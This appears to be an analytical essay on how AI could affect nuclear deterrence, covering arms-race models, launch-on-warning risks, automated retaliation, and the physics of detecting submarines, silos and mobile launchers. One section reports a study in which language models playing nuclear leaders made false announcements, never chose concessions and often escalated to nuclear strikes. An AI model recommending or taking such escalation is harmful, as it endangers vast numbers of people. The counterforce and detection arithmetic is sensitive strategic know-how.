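With p = 0.5, even a 10 per cent chance of mutual restraint raises the threshold from 2 to 12, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 52. The size of the catastrophe matters again once restraint might be mutual. Tan contrasts this model, which covers states that are already racing, with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) on states that have yet to start. They find that cooperation can be stable if the loss from the catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. A secure deterrent might help here as well, because a state that could survive losing the race has less need to rush, and its rival can more easily believe that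 it will wait.

### What a frightened state might do

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that nuclear deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race. If AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, although it might win more proxy wars. If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which will happen. Nuclear weapons are simple, old and not networked, but the systems that transmit launch orders might be open to attack.

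Even if AGI could not disarm anyone, governments might fear that it could, and they would then take the risks.

The most familiar response is to build more warheads. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that China is on course to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave 75, while the same strike today would leave about 30. Extra warheads do not have to be on high alert, but a rival may read them as preparation for an attack and build more of its own.

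Launch on warning is quicker to adopt and more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that fear for their weapons to move towards hair-trigger alert and to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack but produces one convincing false alarm a century. If leaders put the chance of an attack in a given year at 1 in 1,000, an alarm has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. If fear of a rival's AI leads them to put it at 1 in 20, the same alarm seems about 84 per cent likely to be real, even though the sensors are no better or worse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a computer error. An officer who expected a surprise attack might have judged differently.

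Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI could shorten the time for decisions, leaving less time to use a hotline. They also worry that autonomous weapons could do great damage without crossing an obvious nuclear red line, until the victim threatened force to stop them.

A government could also let more people order a launch. In the United States, as far as the public knows, only the president can do so now. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the threat of assassination by AI-guided drones might persuade the country to share that authority more widely. Killing one person would then be less likely to prevent retaliation, but more people could start a nuclear war by mistake or on their own initiative.

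A more extreme step is a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically if the leadership is destroyed. The Soviet Union built a partly automated version, and Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American one. Goldstein and Salib imagine a system that fires unless someone sends a coded cancellation at regular intervals. With that design, a broken communications link would trigger a nuclear attack, so a rival that disrupted the network to prevent retaliation could set it off.

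Goldstein and Salib's last possibility is that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile in place. Missile defences would be useless against this because the weapons would not need to be launched. But the threat is less convincing than it sounds, because nuclear winter in climate models depends mainly on soot from burning cities, and explosions in a remote place would produce far less of it.

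International promises cover only some of these measures. China, France, Britain and the United States have committed to limiting AI in nuclear command, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that the principle of keeping a "human in the loop" has no agreed definitions or means of holding anyone to account. A state could also honour the principle while keeping its missiles ready to launch on warning or giving junior officers authority to fire, since a person would still make the decision.

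### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A threat to start a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing away the steering wheel. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make the threat believable in the same way. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

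Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that Russia had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets, including some in Britain. Humans kept control of the launch in one form of the threat, while in the other Russia's AI would launch automatically if its sensors detected the forbidden action. Each member of the public saw one form, and members of Parliament saw both in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

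| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia would launch by accident | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

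The first survey told people that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later ones left this out, which made them a harder test. MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but, oddly, no more inclined to believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to the public. The effect was also small on the full scale, at 0.18 points out of seven.

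Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, its owner would find that hard to prove and would have good reason to bluff. The experiments also tested a threat made to support an invasion, whereas a state that feared being disarmed would want to guarantee retaliation. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already much more credible, so automation would add less credibility to it. Still, if even some legislators would give way to an automated threat, other states have a reason to distrust a dead hand that its owner describes as purely defensive.

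### Crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how AI systems behave in a nuclear crisis. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be false, and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk that the program would replace it with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

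At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but in two cases the accident rule had pushed a lesser choice to the top of the scale. In the third, Gemini chose it deliberately, four turns into a scenario about fear of a first strike.

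That scenario is the closest to Schelling's problem, but its instructions nearly dictated the outcome. The models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. But in another game with the same instructions, Claude wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and chose to de-escalate.

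GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, it usually went no further than moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other models. With one, it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities, and it won six out of eight games. This resembles the logic of preventive war, in which a state acts because it expects its position to get worse. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

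The rules rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory. Payne had no human players for comparison, although he cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Newer models have since replaced all three he tested. The games are therefore poor evidence of what governments would do, but better evidence that an AI adviser's recommendations can depend heavily on how someone describes the situation. A model that seems cautious in tests without time pressure might recommend a nuclear strike if it reads an intelligence report that time is running out.

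## Finding ballistic missile submarines

A ballistic missile submarine is about 170 metres long, but when submerged it is hidden from almost all the sensors that can track a ship or a truck. Seawater absorbs radar, infrared and ordinary radio signals near the surface, and even blue-green laser light fades out within a few hundred metres. Sound travels much farther, so navies work hard to keep their submarines quiet. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites the 2009 collision between a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as a sign of how hard it is for nuclear submarines to detect one another. He estimates that American missile submarines can operate across tens of millions of square kilometres.

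*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that analysts most often mention as possible new ways to find submarines: quantum sensors, advanced acoustic sensors, satellites, lasers and AI. Sanchez used order-of-magnitude estimates, which are rough but can show whether a technology falls slightly or far short of what a searcher needs. He found that only one application, AI processing of passive sonar, would improve detection, and that it would do so gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

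The summary of his seminar *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a ballistic missile submarine) gives his reasons for rejecting the rest. Quantum and advanced acoustic sensors do not address what limits detection today, and satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible.

### Passive and active sonar

Passive sonar listens for a submarine without making any sound of its own. Whether it succeeds depends on a sum in which every term is in decibels:

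signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

The source level is how loud the submarine is, and the transmission loss is how much its sound fades before it reaches the sonar. The noise level is the background sound of the sea. Array gain comes from combining the signals from many underwater microphones, which suppresses noise from other directions. The detection threshold is how far a signal must stand out before the system reports a submarine. A lower threshold lets the system detect fainter submarines but causes more false alarms. When the signal excess is zero, the sonar has an even chance of detecting the submarine.

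AI can help mainly with the last two terms, by picking out a submarine from a fainter or more cluttered recording. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, which is called spherical spreading, transmission loss grows with the range r as

TL = 20 log10 r

A gain of 6 decibels then doubles the detection range:

10^(6/20) ≈ 2.0

An improvement in detection that doubles a sensor's range quadruples the area it covers. In shallow water, where the surface and the seabed confine the sound, the same improvement can extend the range further, although the seabed also absorbs and scatters some of the sound.

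Acoustic conditions in the ocean often vary by much more than 6 decibels. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change of direction can alter the transmission loss by 20 to 30 decibels, according to measurements that Stefanick cites. Under spherical spreading, 20 decibels changes the range tenfold. Shipping noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, enough to cut detection ranges there by two-thirds if nothing else changed. Warming also affects how sound travels under water. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines this effect, and Environmental Health News' *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection* describes modelling by NATO scientists in which sonar ranges shrink sharply in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

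A submarine can also make itself harder to hear by slowing down. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of American equipment in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. The study estimated that a long array on the seabed could hear a fast submarine at 50 to 90 kilometres and a slow one at 5 to 63 kilometres. It estimated that an array towed behind a ship could hear a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres.

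Stefanick's review of published research supports Sanchez's view of AI. Neural networks can outperform older software when they have enough recordings to learn from, and they do best when combined with models of ocean physics. But their performance falls as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Listening for longer helps, but a simple detector that measures average loudness must listen 16 times as long to gain 6 decibels, and by then the submarine may have turned or the path of the sound may have changed.

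Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But the sound has to travel out and back, so doubling the range takes about 12 decibels more, instead of the 6 needed for a one-way trip. The submarine only needs to hear the outgoing pulse, so it can usually detect the searcher from much farther away than the searcher can detect it, and move away. Active sonar is therefore awkward for an intruder that needs to stay hidden, but it suits a navy guarding its own waters, which can place loud transmitters in some spots and silent receivers in others.

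### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive can therefore detect a submarine only about twice as far away:

10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15

Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, modelled the magnetic signal of America's new Columbia-class submarine. The maker of one existing airborne detector claims a range of 1.2 kilometres. Coy estimates that the most sensitive quantum magnetometers, which measure the field through its effect on atoms or superconducting circuits, might reach about 10 kilometres at best. That estimate ignores natural magnetic noise, and with the noise left after filtering in one airborne study, Coy's formula gives less than 3 kilometres. Navies can also demagnetise their hulls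 or deploy magnetic decoys.

A moving submarine leaves behind turbulence and temperature changes that sometimes reach the surface. In the 1970s, both superpowers began studying whether satellite radar, which works at night and through cloud, could detect these wakes. Chinese simulations that Stefanick quotes suggest that it can in the right conditions. They also suggest that detection is far less likely if the wind is strong or the submarine is slow or deep, and missile submarines on patrol can stay both slow and deep.

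Depth, cloud and power limit the use of lasers to find submarines. CSIS's *Non-Acoustic Submarine Detection* puts the current depth limit at about 200 metres of water, though some people expect it to reach 500. Cloud covers between 50 and almost 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Stefanick calculates the power a satellite's laser would need. The satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second and might need three pulses to catch a hull 10 metres wide, or about 2,000 pulses a second. At one joule per pulse, that is 2 kilowatts, but it would light only a single line of spots beneath the satellite. A strip 10 kilometres wide would need about a thousand such lines, or 2 megawatts. By comparison, laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts.

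These limits count against Pimpale's plan to find submarines with radar and laser satellites. AI might make the satellites much cheaper, but it would not enlarge the wake of a slow, deep submarine.

### Watching an ocean

A sensor with range R covers a circle of area πR². To watch 30 million square kilometres, a state would need about this many sensors with a range of 5 kilometres:

30,000,000 / (π × 5²) ≈ 380,000

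With a range of 50 kilometres, it would need far fewer:

30,000,000 / (π × 50²) ≈ 3,800

Circles can't cover a surface without overlapping, so the real numbers would be about a fifth higher. Both ranges fall within the Chinese estimates for a slow submarine and a seabed array, so uncertainty about the water alone could change the number of sensors needed a hundredfold. Coy cites an estimate of a million floating magnetic detectors with a range of 10 kilometres. That many would roughly cover the entire world ocean, while covering 30 million square kilometres would take about 95,000.

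A network that covers the ocean will also report submarines that are not there. Suppose each of the 3,800 long-range sensors checks 100 directions once a minute and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. The network would produce about 550 false alarms a day while looking for perhaps ten real submarines. Software must then link detections into tracks, and some tracks will be false alarms that happen to line up. Stefanick notes that if false alarms are too dense for a given system, its tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

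AI could be better at finding submarines if it received the raw recordings from every sensor and combined faint signals before deciding what counted as a detection. But sending those recordings is difficult because radio barely works under water and sound carries little data. Stefanick considers 10 kilometres a high estimate for an acoustic link between drones, and a transmitter that loud might reveal where they are. Cables and surface buoys can carry more data, but an enemy can find and disable them.

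The attacker must also keep track of each submarine it finds. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres six hours after the last detection, and about 180,000 after a day. If a network could track each of ten submarines 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would track all ten at once only about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). An attacker could wait for such a moment, but it would have to know how many submarines were at sea and be sure that none of its ten tracks was false.

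### Following submarines with drones

Underwater drones could reduce the need for constant coverage by following each submarine from port. To follow it secretly, a drone would need to be about as quiet as the submarine and at least as fast, and to carry enough energy for a patrol lasting months. Passive sonar mainly gives the direction of a sound, so the drone would also have to manoeuvre to work out the distance.

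Energy severely limits smaller drones. Chinese researchers calculated that one large design with an improved power source could travel 560 kilometres in about 30 hours at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres in about 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour. Drones could work in relays, but the next drone would have to be nearby wherever the submarine went. Stefanick estimates that with a communication range of 10 kilometres, a relay over 10 million square kilometres would need about 100,000 drones on station, and many more in transit or under repair.

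Larger drones may overcome the energy problem. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026) describes two Chinese designs about 40 metres long, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometres. Travelling that far at 10 kilometres an hour would take 77 days. But long-range drones currently depend on diesel engines, which a missile submarine could hear. A small reactor could replace the diesel engine, but it would have to be as quiet as a modern submarine's, and Stefanick expects a nuclear-powered drone to cost nearly as much as a crewed attack submarine.

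A drone ship can carry more fuel than an underwater drone and use satellite links. The Naval Submarine League describes *Sea Hunter*, an American prototype that can travel 10,000 nautical miles while following a submarine. The League also describes an official American scenario in which a small drone tethers itself to a submarine and regularly glides to the surface to report its position. A submarine's own navy would have good opportunities to stop either. A drone ship is visible and cannot easily survive in defended waters, and the navy can look for tethered drones by inspecting hulls and searching the water around its ports.

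### Open ocean and home waters

The United States sends its missile submarines into the open ocean alone and relies on them staying hidden. China and Russia keep most of theirs closer to home, in areas called bastions, where aircraft, attack submarines and coastal defences can protect them. Their submarines have been noisier than American ones, and American allies lie near the routes to the open sea. Longer-range missiles are making bastions more useful. Brookes (2026), the US Navy's intelligence director, testified that China's current submarine-launched missile can reach parts of the United States from within the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines.

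A bastion is a much smaller place to search. Stefanick uses a round figure of 3 million square kilometres for each country's, about a tenth of the area in the coverage sum. He supposes that five missile submarines have spread out, each in a known sector of 600,000 square kilometres, and that two American attack submarines search each sector. They move at 10 kilometres an hour and detect everything within 10 kilometres on either side. Together they sweep 400 square kilometres an hour and would cover a sector in about 63 days. A moving submarine can slip into water that they have already searched, however, so the chance of finding it after t days is

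P = 1 − e^(−t/63)

Searchers would need about six months to have a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine in a bastion. The chance that they had found all five would then be only 77 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent after the first 60 days. If AI doubled the detection range, each search would take half as long, because the searchers would sweep a path twice as wide. Searching the open ocean would take about ten times longer than searching a bastion.

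These figures overstate the attacker's chances, since they assume perfect detection within range, no false alarms and no resistance. Stefanick argues that the same new technologies will protect submarines sooner than they threaten them, because sensors, drones and mines are easier to supply and maintain near home. Russia has been installing seabed sonar, and its Surrogat drone, with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, can imitate a submarine to draw hunters away. Even a looped recording of a real submarine may fool hunters at long range, because shallow water removes some of the details that would reveal it as a recording.

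The longer an attack submarine searches for missile submarines, the more time the defenders have to find it. If their sensors detect intruders at twice the rate at which an intruder detects missile submarines, the defenders will find the intruder first two times out of three. An attack submarine that has already found its target can still be detected if the missile submarine leads it past a line of hidden sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called delousing.

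Stefanick describes a wartime search for submarines that have had time to scatter. In Pimpale's surprise peacetime attack, the attacker might already have followed the few submarines at sea from port, as American attack submarines once followed Soviet ones. Brookes says Chinese military academics worry about this stage of a patrol, when submarines leave port. The longer the American navy can follow every departing Chinese submarine without being noticed, the less it needs a breakthrough in searching the ocean. But China's submarines are getting quieter. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* describes air-cushioned machinery and a new propulsion system on China's recent attack submarines, and similar improvements to its missile submarines would make them harder to follow.

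### The case for transparent oceans

People who expect the oceans to become transparent rely on combining many sensors. If a sonar, a magnetic sensor and a wake detector each gave a false alarm once in a thousand checks, and their errors were independent, all three would give one at the same time only once in a billion checks. AI could therefore use signals too weak to trust individually. But this method requires all three sensors to detect the same submarine. If each has an even chance of doing so, all three will detect it only one time in eight. The magnetic sensor must also be within a few kilometres of the submarine.

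David Stupples, an engineer at City St George's, University of London, expects AI to fuse such data and predict where submarines will go, much as meteorologists moved from observing the weather to forecasting it. According to the university's account of his argument, this could happen by the 2030s. In 2020, an Australian National University panel judged that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s in most circumstances, according to a later addition to the 2017 blog post *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines*.

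Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reported in 2025 on a study by Chinese defence engineers. Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* adds that the 5% figure comes from simulations of a conflict. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, quoted by Asia Times, point out that the system would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the submarines' sounds. A simulation can assume that both are available. Even if the 5% figure held in practice, an attacker hunting ten submarines could easily miss one, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

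China is trying to build a sensor network through its Transparent Ocean programme. Horowitz describes the network as stretching from the seabed to space, with AI software called the Deep Blue Brain to combine the data. Much of it is still in research and prototyping, and he thinks it is unlikely to make the ocean fully transparent because communication under water is difficult. The National Security Policy Center (2026) counts at least five models of very large Chinese underwater drones in service or development, and concludes that American submarines will have less and less room to operate safely inside the first island chain.

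The commander of America's submarine force largely agrees about those waters. Seif (2026), in *Preserving America's Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific*, told a congressional advisory commission to expect "a narrowing of the stealth margin" near chokepoints and other important areas, but not transparency. The narrower margin is a serious problem for attack submarines, which would have to approach Taiwan or the Chinese coast in a war. It matters much less for American missile submarines, whose missiles have a range of about 12,000 kilometres. For now, the Chinese network does more to protect China's own missile submarines than to threaten America's.

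### Inventions that nobody has made yet

Sanchez and Stefanick base their forecasts on technologies that engineers can already describe, and Stefanick looks about 20 years ahead. At the pace of research that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence, a state might make those 20 years of progress in two. But a magnetic field would still weaken with the cube of distance, and no software can recover a sound that has faded into the background noise before reaching any sensor.

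Nobody outside the navies knows how much information today's sonar recordings contain that current software misses. If a perfect algorithm would gain another 3 decibels, detection range would grow by about 40 per cent, and Sanchez's description of gradual progress would hold even for a superintelligence. If it would gain 20 decibels, the range would increase tenfold, and Stefanick's six-month search would take less than three weeks. Sanchez judged AI by results in the unclassified literature, which show only what programmers have achieved so far.

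A superintelligence might also find a way to detect submarines by a signal other than sound. In both world wars, according to a history by the think tank CSBA, submarines and their hunters competed largely above the water, through radio and radar. Someone in 1930 who judged the prospects for finding submarines by the underwater microphones of the day would have missed radar. But the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades looking for an alternative to sound that would work against deep submarines, apparently without success. That makes an easy alternative unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against one that needs far better models of the ocean.

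Mass production could matter more than a new kind of sensor. Ten million drones spread over 30 million square kilometres would be about 1.7 kilometres apart. At that spacing, magnetic sensors only slightly better than today's would leave few gaps, and the drones could relay messages quietly over short distances. At $10,000 each, they would cost $100 billion, which a state with the robot factories Aschenbrenner describes could afford. They would still need power, protection from storms and constant replacement, and a rival would almost certainly notice them.

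Stefanick's optimism also depends partly on rivals improving their sensors and software at about the same pace. That would no longer hold if one country gained a large lead in AI. If the United States led, China would still have the advantage of operating close to its own ports, but its engineers could not match the American software or test their decoys and seabed sensors against it. American submarines would be less exposed to a Chinese lead, because China would have to search the open ocean.

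An attacker might avoid much of the search by stealing information about where submarines patrol, which the physics of seawater does nothing to prevent. If spies or hackers narrowed one submarine's location from 30 million square kilometres to 600,000, the number of sensors with a 5-kilometre range needed to cover the area would fall from 380,000 to about 7,600.

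## Finding and destroying mobile launchers, silos and bombers

Silos can survive everything except a very close explosion, but an attacker already knows where they are, so destroying them depends mostly on accuracy. Mobile launchers are much easier to destroy but much harder to find.

### Silos and the accuracy of missiles

The standard formula for the chance that a warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR / CEP)²)

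LR is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. CEP stands for circular error probable, which is the median miss distance: half the warheads land closer than this and half land farther away. If the two are equal, the chance is 0.50. Halving the miss distance doubles the ratio, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.5^4 ≈ 0.94

A higher yield is a poor substitute for accuracy, because a warhead's lethal radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive yield. Doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Press puts the median miss distance of the best American ballistic missile at 183 metres in the mid-1980s and about 60 metres now, if an improved fuze is counted as extra accuracy. By the cube-root rule, a warhead of about 12 kilotons could now do what took 335 kilotons in 1985.

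In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press used unclassified targeting models and mapping software to estimate how much such changes had weakened nuclear arsenals. The table gives their results for silos, taken from their later summary, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*.

| | 1985 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one warhead from an American land-based missile destroys a silo | 54% | About 75% |
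| Chance that one warhead from an American submarine destroys a silo | Under 10% | About 80% |
| Silos left after an attack on 200 | 42 | 0 |

(A policy brief on the same study, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives about 90 per cent for the submarine warhead.) The 1985 attack used two land-based warheads per silo. Each had a 46 per cent chance of failing, so about 42 silos survived:

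200 × 0.46² ≈ 42

Firing two warheads at each silo would still leave eight silos intact if each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and two if the chance were 90 per cent. To get close to zero, the attacker has to use more warheads per silo or replace the warheads that fail.

For decades, attackers could not usefully aim more than two warheads at a silo, because the first explosions would destroy warheads arriving later, a problem known as fratricide. Warheads must arrive at least three to five seconds apart to survive one another's blast and radiation. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that would wreck any warhead flying through it. If the first warhead missed, the dust would soon shield the silo. Lieber and Press argue that accurate warheads almost always either destroy the silo or malfunction on the way, and that a missile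 that breaks down early leaves no dust. If so, an attacker could send four warheads to each silo. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, an average of only 0.3 out of 200 silos would survive, but the attack would take 800 warheads. Replacing only the missiles that visibly fail would take fewer warheads, and American crews can retarget a spare missile within minutes.

Greater accuracy might also reduce deaths. During the Cold War, destroying a silo meant exploding a large warhead at ground level, which throws up radioactive dust. A smaller, more accurate warhead could destroy the silo by exploding high enough in the air to cause what Lieber and Press call "virtually no radioactive fallout". This is the basis for Pimpale's claim that better guidance would weaken the nuclear taboo. But the physicist von Hippel (2017) argues in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear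 Arsenal Vulnerability"* that an American first strike on Russia or China would inevitably kill millions, because it would also need to hit airfields, command centres and warhead stores, some of which are in or near cities.

The models leave out the victim's response. Lieber and Press acknowledge that the result would depend on how good the attacker's intelligence was and on whether the victim launched its missiles on warning, leaving only empty silos to destroy. They see their figures as evidence of a trend, not a forecast for any particular attack.

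In 2017 they concluded from this trend that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. They reason that further cuts would leave fewer targets to destroy while non-nuclear weapons and the sensors that guide them kept improving. The United States will build most of those sensors and weapons for conventional war anyway, so they think it would gain little by holding back.

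### The critics of Lieber and Press

Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) debated with Lieber and Press in *Correspondence* whether technology had brought a new era of deterrence or the study was a "new error". Other critics wrote to *Physics and Society*, an American Physical Society newsletter. One of them, Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, objected that the argument identified no threat to submarines. Lieber and Press replied that submarines had been vulnerable during parts of the Cold War and could be again.

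Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, then at MIT, accepted the study's calculations about silos but doubted that they mattered much, because only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos and it had been well known for decades that silos were vulnerable. They found the argument about sensors much weaker, because it listed improvements that help the searcher without comparing them with those that help the side in hiding. They also thought the study gave too little support for its claim that conventional weapons could destroy most nuclear targets.

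In their reply, Lieber and Press noted that many states protect aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts in hardened shelters, which accurate weapons also threaten. They agreed that countermeasures can work, but said that rich, technically advanced states could afford them more easily. They also cited a 1976 article in which John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin listed the breakthroughs a disarming strike would need. Lieber and Press said that all of these breakthroughs had since happened.

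The objection about silos is weaker than it was in 2018, because China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. But AI would add little to attacks on silos, because missiles became this accurate through better gyroscopes, star sightings and fuzes, and most of the remaining failures are breakdowns. AI would matter much more in the search for mobile launchers, where Carr and MacDonald found the evidence weakest.

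### How far a launcher can drive

Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and each warhead destroys any launcher within 5 kilometres. The launcher could have gone in any direction, so the area that the attacker must cover grows with the square of the time since it last knew the launcher's position. After 30 minutes the launcher could be anywhere in

π × 30² ≈ 2,800 square kilometres

which takes about 36 warheads to cover.

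| Minutes between the last known position and the explosion | Area to cover (square km) | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 1 |
| 14 | 616 | 8 |
| 30 | 2,827 | 36 |
| 90 | 25,447 | 324 |

Because circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, the real numbers above one would be at least a fifth higher.

A mobile launcher can keep moving while the warhead is in flight. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) gives a flight time of 14 minutes for a submarine-launched missile travelling 4,000 kilometres. Even an attacker watching the launcher live when it fired would therefore need about eight warheads. To use only one, the attacker would have to fire from much closer or steer the warhead in flight. Press says American nuclear missiles generally accept no outside signals in flight, because an enemy could use the same channel to corrupt them.

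Launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker. Li modelled China's DF-31 missile, using China's average road density and a lethal radius of 2.9 kilometres. At 20 kilometres an hour, destroying a launcher whose starting point was known would take two warheads, or four where roads were dense. At 40 kilometres an hour it would take 8 to 16, and at 90 it would take 40 to 80, though Li doubted that a launcher could safely go that fast. He concluded that if the United States knew where the launchers were when the attack began, it could destroy all 20 that he expected China to build.

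Destroying China's present force of about 130 launchers would take between 1,040 and 2,080 warheads, at Li's estimate of 8 to 16 per launcher. The United States assigns about 2,700 warheads to its submarines and land-based missiles, but many of those warheads are in storage, and it would need hundreds more for China's silos. Li also assumed that China would have no early warning, which it has since acquired. But his figures apply only to launchers that are already moving, and one warhead might destroy several launchers in a garrison.

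### Watching the roads from space

Satellite cameras need daylight and mostly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that such cameras can see a typical place on land about 30 per cent of the time. Using hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that cameras could have seen all four at once for less than 1 per cent of the year.

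Radar has neither limit. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a satellite's path to imitate a much larger antenna, which gives detailed images of stationary objects. A second mode detects moving vehicles by the small change in the frequency of their echoes. When a launcher stops, the second mode can no longer detect it, and the satellite must find it again in the first mode among everything else parked nearby. The system Li examined could not detect anything moving towards or away from the radar at less than 2.4 kilometres an hour.

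The minimum size of the search depends on the revisit time, the interval between one useful look and the next. Lieber and Press calculated that American radar satellites could image the roads around North Korea's missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the country's entire road network continuously. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points to a footnote in which they admit that this result does not apply to Russia or China. China has about 80 times North Korea's area, and Russia about 140 times.

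Continuous coverage of such large countries has so far been too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined large radar satellites costing about $1 billion each. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it would have taken 88 of them to see a given place 75 per cent of the time at one-metre resolution. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit. Matching the 88 large satellites would take roughly 8,800 small ones, at a total of $44 billion to $88 billion, so using small satellites would at best roughly halve the cost.

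In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites searching for mobile launchers. He found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. If AI cut costs tenfold, as Pimpale expects, the system would cost tens of billions. A superpower could afford that, so expense may not protect mobile launchers for long.

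Software then has to find the launchers in the pictures. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) stresses that it must do so accurately, across huge amounts of data, and fast enough to guide an attack. Suppose 130 launchers share the roads with 300,000 large lorries, and the software mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher. It would report 300 false launchers along with the real ones. Looking repeatedly would remove many of these errors, but not where a lorry closely resembles a launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran believe that the two would have been impossible to tell apart in satellite pictures.

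Press is more optimistic about AI, because machine learning is good at finding faint patterns in noisy data and has more data to learn from every year. It could learn which garages launchers use, which vehicles escort them and which routes their crews prefer. But Fetter and Sankaran expect states to keep some of their countermeasures out of peacetime exercises. Software trained on those exercises would have no data on the hidden countermeasures until a war, when it would have no chance to learn from its mistakes.

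### Hiding in the gaps

A launcher crew that knows when satellites will pass can defeat tracking, as the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), a sample research proposal, explains. The searcher starts with a good idea of where each launcher is. The launcher stays hidden while satellites are overhead and drives during gaps in coverage, which may last tens of minutes. Each move adds to the places where the launcher might be, until the searcher sees it again.

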